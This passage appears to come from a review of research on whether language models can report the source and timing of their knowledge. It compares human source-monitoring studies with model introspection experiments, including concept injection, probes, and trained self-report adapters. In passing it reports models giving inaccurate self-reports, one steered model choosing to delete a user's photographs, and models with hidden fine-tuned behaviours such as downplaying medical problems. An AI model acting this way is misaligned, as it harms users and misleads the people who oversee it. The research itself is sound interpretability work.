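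If the system also kept a note in the attached store, the assistant would probably name the note as its source, as the models did when a document stated a fact they had already learned. Deleting the note would change only the prompt, but it could change the report from "context" to "knowledge" even if the fact had been in the weights all along. The botanist might then wrongly conclude that the fact had just been consolidated.

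## How do models compare with people at remembering where information came from?

People often know a fact without knowing how they learned it, and an assistant could make some of the same mistakes about the greenhouse. Patients with severe amnesia can repeat a fact minutes after hearing it without remembering that anyone told them. Young children often say they have always known something they have only just learned. In the closest test of language models, six models did little better than guessing, on average, when asked where words from earlier in the same conversation had come from.

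### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists call the ability to remember where information came from *source monitoring*. An encyclopedia entry titled *Source Monitoring* gives the example of wondering whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it. In a review also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out an influential account in which memories don't come with a label stating their source, so people usually have to infer it. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. People also use what they know about the world. Someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined it.

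A model could in principle make similar inferences. The training-order signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found might be a clue, but an ambiguous one, because further training on an old fact makes it look new.

In the *remember/know procedure*, people report what recalling something is like. They answer "remember" if they can recall the moment they learned it, and "know" if they are sure of it but can't recall that moment. Gardiner (1988) traces the procedure to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who had people mark items in a memory test with an "R" if they remembered them. A colleague of the botanist might remember her announcing the greenhouse's name at a meeting, but a year later might only know that it is called Pelican.

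### Recalling a fact but not the lesson

In *source amnesia*, a person remembers a fact but not being taught it. Clinicians have described such cases since at least 1911. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, measured the effect in eight patients with severe memory disorders from causes including early Alzheimer's disease, head injury and encephalitis.

Two experimenters, a man and a woman, sat at opposite ends of a table and asked each patient questions such as "What job did Bob Hope's father have?" The answers were invented, so the patient could have learned them only in that room. After supplying the answer ("fireman"), the experimenters asked one or four other questions and then repeated the first. If the patient now answered correctly, they asked how the patient knew. This took a few minutes at most.

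The patients recalled 30% of the 32 invented facts. For 39% of the facts they recalled, they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. They usually said they had guessed or worked out the answer, but sometimes they made up a source. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, then said she had read it in a newspaper.

Schacter and colleagues distinguish source amnesia from *source forgetting*, in which a person knows they learned the fact during the experiment but names the wrong experimenter. To find out whether a weak memory is enough to produce source amnesia, they taught 54 invented facts to 24 students and tested half the students after 20 minutes and the other half after a week. The students tested after a week recalled 31% of the facts, about as many as the patients had. The table covers only facts that people recalled.

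| | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after a few minutes at most | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The students often forgot who had told them a fact, but almost always knew that they had learned it in the experiment, so a weak memory doesn't explain the patients' errors. The rate of source amnesia ranged from 6% to 100% among the patients, and was higher in those who did poorly on two tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage. Frontal damage alone did not seem to be enough to cause these errors, since four other patients who had signs of it but no severe memory disorder made none. The samples were small, and Schacter and colleagues looked for the frontal-lobe link only after seeing the results.

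The experiment also included ten questions about well-known facts, such as what Al Capone did, as a control that Mouchon's probe lacked. The patients correctly attributed all of these facts to school, television or another outside source. By contrast, they named neither experimenter for only 39% of the new facts, so their answers still contained some information about the source.

An assistant that learned the name Pelican overnight would make the same kind of error as the patients if it attributed the name to its original training, and an error more like the students' if it said that a different user had told it the name.

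### Children who say they have always known

In *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition*, Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) ran four experiments in which they taught young children something new and then asked how long the children had known it. Four- and five-year-olds tended to say that they had known new facts about animals and chemistry demonstrations for a long time, and that other children would know them too. When the experimenters taught new colour words, five-year-olds could tell them from familiar ones but four-year-olds could not. The younger children did better when the experimenters made it obvious that they were teaching.

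Most of the children seem to have understood questions about time. In *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred* (2016), Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen note that 90% of the children in one of these experiments correctly said they had just received a sticker. A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, attributes the errors about knowledge to difficulty understanding what it means to know something, rather than to a wish to seem clever. According to the summary, young children have trouble even saying whether they have known the word "green" for longer than "chartreuse", which they learned a minute earlier.

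Tang and colleagues attribute more of the children's errors to the wording of the question. In two earlier studies they review, children were right 81% and 83% of the time when asked which of two things they had known longer, but only 44% and 35% when asked whether they had known something "yesterday". To test the effect of wording more strictly, they taught 55 three- to five-year-olds invented facts a week apart, including "grambees eat grass" and "wugs sleep in the sand". Minutes after the second lesson, they asked which fact the children had learned "before today" and which they had learned "a longer time ago".

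In the first experiment, the children averaged 1.00 out of 2 on the "before today" questions about learning, the same as guessing, and 1.53 on the "longer time ago" questions. In the second, "longer time ago" again worked better overall, although answers about learning were only marginally better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the children had not forgotten the lesson. If so, a child's claim to have always known a fact is poor evidence that it has become settled knowledge, and an assistant's claim to have always known the greenhouse's name would be equally poor evidence that the name is in its weights.

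The wording may matter for models in the same way, since Izawa and colleagues' models also did better when they could compare answers than when they judged one alone.

The type of fact also affects how well people recognise it as new. The University of Illinois describes a study by Shelbie Sutherland and Andrei Cimpian in which children aged four to seven often felt they had already known a new fact about a whole category, such as "opossums make their homes in foliage". They were better at recognising that a fact was new when it was about one opossum. A comparison of new and old facts in a model could therefore be misleading if one set is more general than the other.

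### From remembering to knowing

Adults also lose track of how they learned things. Schacter and colleagues ask whether the reader remembers who first told them that George Washington was the first US president. Most people couldn't answer and wouldn't consider that a memory problem.

Conway, Gardiner and colleagues (1997), in *Changes in memory awareness during learning*, studied how this happens in first-year psychology students. The students took multiple-choice exams after four lecture courses and three research methods courses, and the researchers later retested them on one of the lecture courses. For each answer, they said whether they remembered learning it, just knew it, found it familiar or had guessed.

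In exams after the lecture courses, the stronger students stood out by *remembering* more of their answers, whereas in research methods they stood out by *knowing* more. By the later retest, they stood out by knowing more on the lecture course too. Conway and colleagues suggest that the knowledge had moved from *episodic memory*, which holds particular experiences, to *semantic memory*, which holds general knowledge.

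*Memory awareness and schematization* (2001) describes a follow-up study that found the shift in a research methods course but not in a lecture course. Comparing stronger and weaker students doesn't establish that any one fact moved from one kind of memory to the other. But the results fit McClelland and colleagues' account of slow learning in the neocortex. A student who uses control groups every week needs to know what they are for, but rarely needs to remember the lecture that introduced them.

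People can forget the moment they learned a fact as a normal result of consolidation. This seems to happen gradually. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which children aged four to nine remembered the moment they had learned a fact in 35% of their answers, even though they had done most of that learning months before.

By this standard, an assistant could answer "Pelican" and say only that it knew the name, but it would be wrong to invent a history, such as having learned the name in pretraining. People come to know a fact without remembering its source by gradually forgetting the experience of learning it, whereas a model trained on practice exchanges like those of Dennis and colleagues may never have had a memory of the lesson.

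### Testing models on their own words

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a human test of *reality monitoring*, the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what one perceived from what one imagined, using word pairs from an earlier study of people. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received the first word and a blank, and had to generate the second. It then had to label the second word "external" if the user had supplied it or "internal" if the model had.

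The six models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. All date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models are now available, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

When the question came immediately, the models made no mistakes about their own words, but their accuracy on the user's words varied. Llama 3.3 was right 94.4% of the time when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the task was spread over four turns. The basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma was right only 47.9% of the time over four turns.

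Some of these errors began before the model reached the source question. When the same Gemma model did everything in one reply, it failed to repeat the user's word in 63.2% of trials. A model that replaces the user's word with one of its own and then answers "internal" is arguably right about the word it produced. Copying errors were the strongest predictor of wrong labels, but not the only cause. In the four-turn version, this Gemma model copied far more accurately but still labelled only 53.5% of the correctly copied words as the user's.

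For the delayed test, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before any questions about sources. The researchers then gave it the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. They ran 4,800 of these conversations, and in half of them the model received feedback on each answer at the start of the next trial. The last column below averages the other two, and guessing would score 50%.

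| Delayed test | User's words labelled correctly | Model's own words labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

### A change in memory or a change in the default answer?

Ranjan and colleagues emphasise that the models' own words were the easiest to identify immediately but the hardest to identify later. Much of this reversal could come from a change in which answer the models favoured. A model that always answers "internal", for example, gets all its own words right and all the user's words wrong. In the immediate test, most models favoured "internal". In the delayed test without feedback, one of the larger Gemma models labelled every one of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations.

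To separate this kind of bias from a real ability to tell the sources apart, the researchers calculated a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of the model's own words labelled "internal") − z(share of the user's words labelled "internal")

The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. If a model answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word, d′ is 0, even if it strongly favours one answer. Psychologists also use *multinomial models* to separate people's memory for a source from their guesses.

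Without feedback, d′ was close to 0 for most of the models, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20. The overall average of 57% therefore combines one model that could do the task with several that mostly couldn't. Size alone didn't explain the difference, because Llama 4 has more parameters in total than Llama 3.3 but performed more like the smaller models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more, since Llama 4 uses only some of its parameters at a time. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested so few models.

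Feedback removed the gap between the two kinds of word, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.6%. Overall, it seems to have changed how often the models said "internal" more than how well they could tell the sources apart. Its effects varied widely between models. Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28 in the shorter conversations, while the basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma's fell to −0.95, meaning it was wrong more often than if it had guessed. Ranjan and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so they can't say why.

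Feedback also more than tripled the odds of a copying error. Copying errors don't explain the poor results after a delay, because without feedback the models still mislabelled about a fifth of the user's words that they had copied correctly.

### Confidence after a delay

The models rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 6. In the immediate test, they were generally more confident when they were right. After the delay, the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.001 points. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Confidence depended far more on which model answered than on whether the answer was right.

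Llama 3.3 was the most accurate model, but its confidence was among the most misleading. With feedback in the shorter conversations, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. This happened mainly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. For the user's words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide, but a user who saw only the confidence rating would still have been misled.

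People have a similar weakness. Ranjan and colleagues report that when participants in the earlier word-pair study judged words they had imagined, they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People in these experiments also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw, and the models erred in the same direction after a delay without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues explain this with Johnson's framework, in which perceived items leave richer memories. That explanation seems doubtful for the models, because a language model processes the user's words and its own as the same kind of token, and d′ scores near zero suggest a preference for one answer rather than a richer memory of the user's words. Related word pairs encourage false memories in people, but they made the models slightly better at copying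 in the immediate test and had almost no effect on the models' judgements about sources.

The bigger difference is that people in a memory experiment have no transcript. The delayed test took place in the same conversation as the word pairs, so the model could still see whether the user had supplied a second word or left a blank. Someone with only the transcript could have answered every question correctly by finding the pair and checking. A model that answered wrongly had failed to use evidence in its context, whereas the amnesic patients had no record of the lesson to consult. The delay also consisted of more text rather than time, and no information moved into the model's weights.

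A software setting may have affected these results. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in the program Ollama and left the maximum context length at its default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest word pairs might have dropped out, so the model couldn't have checked them. The paper doesn't report how long the conversations were. Llama 3.3's results suggest that at least that model could still use many of the pairs.

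In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model a list of 48 words to memorise, following a test that Tulving had used with people. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model recognised every listed word it was asked about and no others. When the questions came later in the conversation, it said "yes" to 46% of the listed words and 41% of unrelated ones, compared with 71% and 18% for people in Tulving's delayed test. When asked later for the word at a particular position, such as the first, the model answered from some other list, in one case a list of fruits. This could happen if the original list were no longer in its context, and Chauvet mentions context length as a possible cause of some of the failures.

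Schacter and colleagues' design would be a better starting point for testing facts stored in the weights. Two users could each teach an assistant some invented facts, and the system could train on those conversations overnight. A researcher could then ask about the facts in a new chat with no notes attached, mixed with questions about equally obscure facts from pretraining. Attributing a new fact to pretraining would be source amnesia, and naming the wrong user would be source forgetting. The training material would have to identify the user who taught each fact, because otherwise the assistant couldn't learn who did.

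## Why does information inside a model fail to reach its report?

Often, it seems, because the model has never learned to turn that information into an answer. Researchers study the problem by making a known change to a model's activations and then asking the model about it. In the clearest cases, a linear probe finds the change almost every time, while the model's own answers are no better than guesses. Five explanations could account for this gap:

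- The signal is too weak for the model to use.
- The signal is strong somewhere in the network but absent where the answer forms.
- The signal reaches that point, but the model has not learned to connect it to words.
- The model answers from habit, repeating what training taught it that an AI says about itself.
- The change makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, which hides what it could otherwise report.

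These experiments use brief, artificial changes rather than learned facts, but they can help explain why an assistant might fail to report a recency signal like the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

### Injecting a concept

Most of this work builds on a method that Lindsey calls *concept injection*. Lindsey found a pattern of activations for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this pattern to one of the model's layers pushes the model towards the concept without changing any text. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked the models whether they detected one and what it was about. A model succeeded only if it reported the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection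 from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better or worse.

Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones made the model talk about the concept and lose track of the question. In one failure, the model denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept was "ocean", so it had affected the model's wording but not its answer. The model also did worse when the question was less specific. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes"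 answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a provenance report. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude said it had meant to say it. Its answer about where the word came from therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, even though the question didn't mention injections.

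### Eight models that could not report a change

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight openly available models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave them ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their computation, for instance by setting some activations to zero, and asked whether anything had changed. *Sham trials*, in which nothing was altered, showed how often each model reported a change anyway.

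The study includes over 78,000 measurements, but its most precise result comes from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is about chance. The comparison of all eight models has 508 usable pairs and was also at chance overall. Some of the models rarely gave an answer that Ferrara's software could read, so the evidence about them is weak.

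In the eight-model comparison, Qwen and Mistral failed in opposite ways. Qwen reported no change in every real and sham trial with a readable answer. Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of real trials, but also in 89.5% of sham trials.

Both models nonetheless contained the information. At the layer Ferrara altered, a probe distinguished real trials from sham ones with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. At later layers, it made no errors on 48 test examples from either model. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes. It detected all 100 new ones and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials, so the test could register correct reports.

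Qwen always said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after a real change and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, the highest of the eight models. The change may simply have disrupted Qwen's processing and made it less sure of any answer. A user who saw the lower number couldn't tell what had caused it.

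### Finding the altered sentence

Models can do much better when they only have to say where a change happened. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences. They either set randomly chosen activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise. Neither disturbance has a meaning that could push the model towards a revealing word.

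Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) chose the right sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. They could still answer simple questions about the text, such as which sentence was about animals, so they were not just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

How often a model can locate a change to its activations also depends on which layer researchers alter. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to the activations for one of them. The model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

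*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper limit in Llama 3.1 8B. The model identified which of ten sentences contained an injection with up to 88% accuracy when the injection was made in the earliest layers, but did no better than chance when it was made beyond layer 8 of 32. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough remaining layers to process the change before its effect fades.

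The same Llama model performed at chance in Ferrara's study but succeeded in Fornasiere and colleagues' study, so the design of the test matters a lot. Ferrara made every change at layer 8 or later, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed all the layers. Ferrara also asked whether anything had changed, a question a model can answer with the same word every time. Ferrara's result is strong evidence that two models couldn't report certain changes when asked in a certain way, but it doesn't show that they can't report internal changes at all.

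### Is the signal too weak?

Weak signals explain some of the failures. Fornasiere and colleagues also showed models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. When it hadn't, every model said "yes" at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest disturbance strengths, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

But a signal can be strong enough to change what a model does and still be missing from its report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a "pain" vector into Qwen2.5-32B. Other researchers had found the vector by comparing a model's activations for descriptions of pain with those for fear, sadness and similar states. With this vector, the model chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. Yet when asked what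 had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

The experiment shows that a pattern of activations had a large effect on Qwen's choices but no matching effect on its account of itself. It doesn't establish that Qwen felt anything.

### Is it missing where the answer forms?

The probe in Ferrara's first study averaged the activations across the whole prompt, so it could have succeeded even if the information never reached the position where the model begins its answer.

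Two of the other experiments examined that position. Rubin and colleagues' probe, reading the last token before the answer, identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time in the finished OLMo base model. In the pain experiments, a probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Ferrara also added the pain vector directly at the report token, at seven depths in the network, and the two smaller models tested this way still didn't answer "pain". For these changes, at least, the reports failed even though the information had reached that position.

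Sometimes a signal survives through most of the model's layers, then fades in the last few. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed this using the *logit lens*, a method that converts activations from a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" in their 64-layer Qwen model approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers.

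Lederman and Mahowald (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied an injection that had taken place, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. The models seem to have leaned towards the right answer at first, then reversed that lean before replying.

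### Has training taught the model to say no?

One possible cause of that reversal is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training data of two model families for the stock phrases AIs use to deny being conscious. These phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations that developers used afterwards. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study wasn't about memory. Still, a model that has learned to deny having inner states might give the same kind of reply when asked whether anything inside it has changed.

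*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers removed a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8% of injected concepts instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The same study identified internal features that push Gemma towards answering "no" by default and become less active after an injection. When the researchers restored these features to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes attention heads with a similar role in three smaller models. Changing the output of 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, could stop a model from reporting a change even when other heads supplied its location.

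A default "no" is also useful, because without it a model may claim changes that never happened. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as when there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared after *preference optimization*, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fornasiere and colleagues found that this stage also made OLMo more reluctant to say that a sentence had been disturbed, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance. Preference optimization seems to affect how much evidence the model needs before it says "yes".

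However, habitual denial can't explain the pain results. Ferrara repeated those tests on Qwen models with an adapter that removes their trained reply that AIs don't have feelings, and the models still didn't name the pain.

The botanist's assistant could have a similar habit. If developers had trained it to say that it never learns from conversations, it might deny having learned the name Pelican overnight, whatever its activations contained.

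### Does the change make the model say yes?

An injection can also push a model towards "yes" regardless of the question. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and at one setting it appeared to be right 97.3% of the time. But the same injection raised the chance of a "yes" just as much when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

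The bias made the model seem able to detect injections, though its answers provided no evidence that it could. It also hid a real ability, since the same model located altered sentences with up to 88% accuracy. Asking which sentence changed avoids the problem because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any one sentence.

This bias varies among larger models. Lindsey found none in Claude Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found little in Qwen3-235B on plain factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts. At one setting, injections led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias can't explain all of its success at that setting. At many other layers, it was just as likely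 to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

A bias towards "yes" fits some of Mistral's behaviour in Ferrara's study, although Mistral also said "yes" in most sham trials, when there was no injection to cause the bias. Such a bias can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B always said "no".

### A signal the model hasn't learned to report

OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from throughout its training, so Rubin and colleagues could compare the probe's accuracy with the model's own at different stages. Very early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe could already identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of the base model's training, the probe had improved only slightly, to 99.1%, while the model had reached 89.6%. The model had learned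 to report information that was already easy to read from its activations.

A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use. Rubin and colleagues showed this in networks whose weights were still random. After a strong alteration, a probe identified the right sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when nothing had been altered. An untrained network hasn't learned to use information, but the alteration still leaves a trace as it spreads through the layers, and the probe learns to detect that trace from hundreds of labelled examples.

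Even when the probe and the model are both right, they may rely on different features of the activations. The same may be true of the recency probes.

### Accurate reports can come long after the behaviour

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how a model comes to describe something it has learned. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character's preferences gave different weights to five attributes, including noise and price. The training data showed only the choices, not the weights.

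In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model what weights it would use for each character. They compared its replies with the weights they inferred from its actual choices. The table shows the correlations at two points in training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the hidden preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
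| Reports match the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose well but could barely describe how it was choosing. Its reports became accurate later, even though nobody had trained it to give them.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest this happened because the preferences moved to earlier layers. To examine this explanation, they trained more versions of the model from the two checkpoints, each on one new character. In the versions with accurate reports, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the versions with inaccurate reports, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. If a model's reports draw on layer 38, they can't easily reflect a preference that the model only computes eleven layers later.

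An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this idea. When the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, it learned to choose well but not to report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. But a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model learned to report accurately without the same delay, although its preferences were also in earlier layers.

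These results could explain how an assistant might use the greenhouse's name, Pelican, correctly after overnight training and still be unable to say anything about having learned it. But the model reported what it preferred, not when it acquired the preference, so more practice with the name might not help the assistant say when it learned it.

A missing learned connection between the information and the report best explains Ferrara's results with Qwen2.5-7B. The information was easy to read in the model's late layers, and brief training was enough for the model to report it perfectly. Izawa and colleagues found the same with quantization. Neither result proves that the original models lacked only a link to words, since training may also have created new ways of detecting the change.

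### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Sometimes only part of the information about a change reaches the report. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections in Lederman and Mahowald's most effective layer, but it named the injected concept at most 13.9% of the time in any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual but has to guess what it is.

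Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more specific information in a smaller Qwen model when they gave it a list of nine concepts and read its answer from a layer near the end. The model almost always identified "programming" and usually identified "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes related words more likely anyway, so the model may be able to pick the right word from a list without recognising that anything was injected.

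The smaller Qwen model also couldn't tell what kind of change it had undergone. In some versions of the prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told it that they had finetuned its weights, when they had actually altered its activations. It detected the change about as well as when they described the change correctly. So if an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether overnight training has changed its weights, it may be responding to some other disturbance and taking the explanation from the question.

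In other cases, there may be no readable signal to report. In Xia and colleagues' tip-of-the-tongue study, the six models persistently failed to produce 15% to 29% of the English words from their definitions. They could still recognise about 11 of these words for every one they couldn't. Neither the models' replies nor the signals computed from them reliably separated the words they could recognise from those they couldn't. How often a model said a word was on the tip of its tongue depended on its family, which suggests that these answers reflected habit more than a reading of the model's own state.

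The distinction between the two kinds of word is also uncertain, because a model can sometimes recognise a word by working out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time.

The assistant might be unable to answer the botanist's question for the same reason. If consolidation leaves no distinct trace, the assistant has nothing to report about it.

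## Can training or system design make the reports reliable?

The most dependable way to tell the botanist where the name Pelican came from is to have the assistant's software record the name when she says it. Developers could instead train the model to report on its own internal state, or have a separate model read that state. Both methods have worked in some experiments, but neither has yet given reliable answers about when a model learned a given fact.

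| Remedy | What it needs | What it has achieved | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to report | Many examples with known answers | High accuracy on changes like those in training | Often, when the change is of a new kind |
| Use a separate reader | The model's activations, or its weights from before and after learning | Occasional correct descriptions of new facts | On most facts so far |
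| Keep a record | Software that stores the source and date and shows them to the model | Far fewer misuses of unconfirmed claims | When a rewrite drops the source, or nobody wrote the record |

### Training the model to report

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used the test of finding an altered sentence as a training task. They showed small Llama models ten sentences, added a concept vector to the activations for one of them, and trained a LoRA adapter to complete the reply with that sentence's number. They varied the injection strength and, in the most successful version, also the layer. The table shows the models' accuracy on concepts held back from training, averaged over many layers and strengths. Guessing would score 10%.

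| Model size | Before training | After training on concepts | After training on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

Before training, the two larger models could already find the sentence every time at their best layer and strength, so training mainly widened the range of settings that worked. The smallest model improved from 15.4% to 100% at its best setting.

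The skill carried over to new concepts, but less well to new layers and tasks. When Hahami and colleagues always injected at the same layer during training, the smallest model averaged only 28.2% across layers. They also tested the models on a task not included in training, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they count as generalisation. But guessing would score 50%, so the average rose mostly because the model no longer picked the weaker sentence more often than the stronger one. It did reach 100% at its best settings, so some of the skill transferred. It is still unknown whether the skill extends to changes that arise naturally.

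Every training example contained an injection, and the reply that the models learned to complete began with a statement that they had detected one. The models therefore had no practice at reporting that there was no injection. An assistant trained this way to pick out the facts it was taught the night before might pick one even after a night with no training.

Earlier attempts also leave it unclear whether the reports would be reliable for new kinds of change. The adapter that learned to report quantization failed on other quantization methods, and the model that named an alias's training stage with 79.8% accuracy was not tested in a comparable way.

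Other researchers have trained models to describe what fine-tuning taught them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained copies of a model to show known behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, then trained one adapter to make the copies describe their own behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried this approach on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the adapter failed completely, more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model didn't have.

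Kutsyk and Zieliński did better by training a separate adapter for each model. They compared the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts, and trained the adapter to keep the difference active while the model described itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones, but it requires the fine-tuning data. That requirement is reasonable when looking for a hidden behaviour, which may be broader than anything in the data. It makes less sense for the greenhouse's name, because anyone with the training file could search it for "Pelican".

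Training models to explain their answers may generalise better. *Training models to predict and explain their in the wild* describes models that learned to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. It reports that the skill carried over to a dataset absent from training, where the models had to say whether a hint had influenced their answer. This is close to asking whether a model used a document, but it concerns the current prompt rather than facts learned weeks earlier.

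### Right answers from the wrong cue

A trained report can be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train the assistant to label facts as recent or old, and all the recent examples, but none of the old ones, are names of people's greenhouses, boats and dogs. The assistant could label every example correctly by recognising private names, and would still call a name like Pelican recent three years later.

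Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a related problem, *causal bypassing*, in which a change that researchers make to a model leads to a correct report that doesn't depend on the state it describes. They warn that reports based on fixed self-knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking", may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply the right description for all of them.

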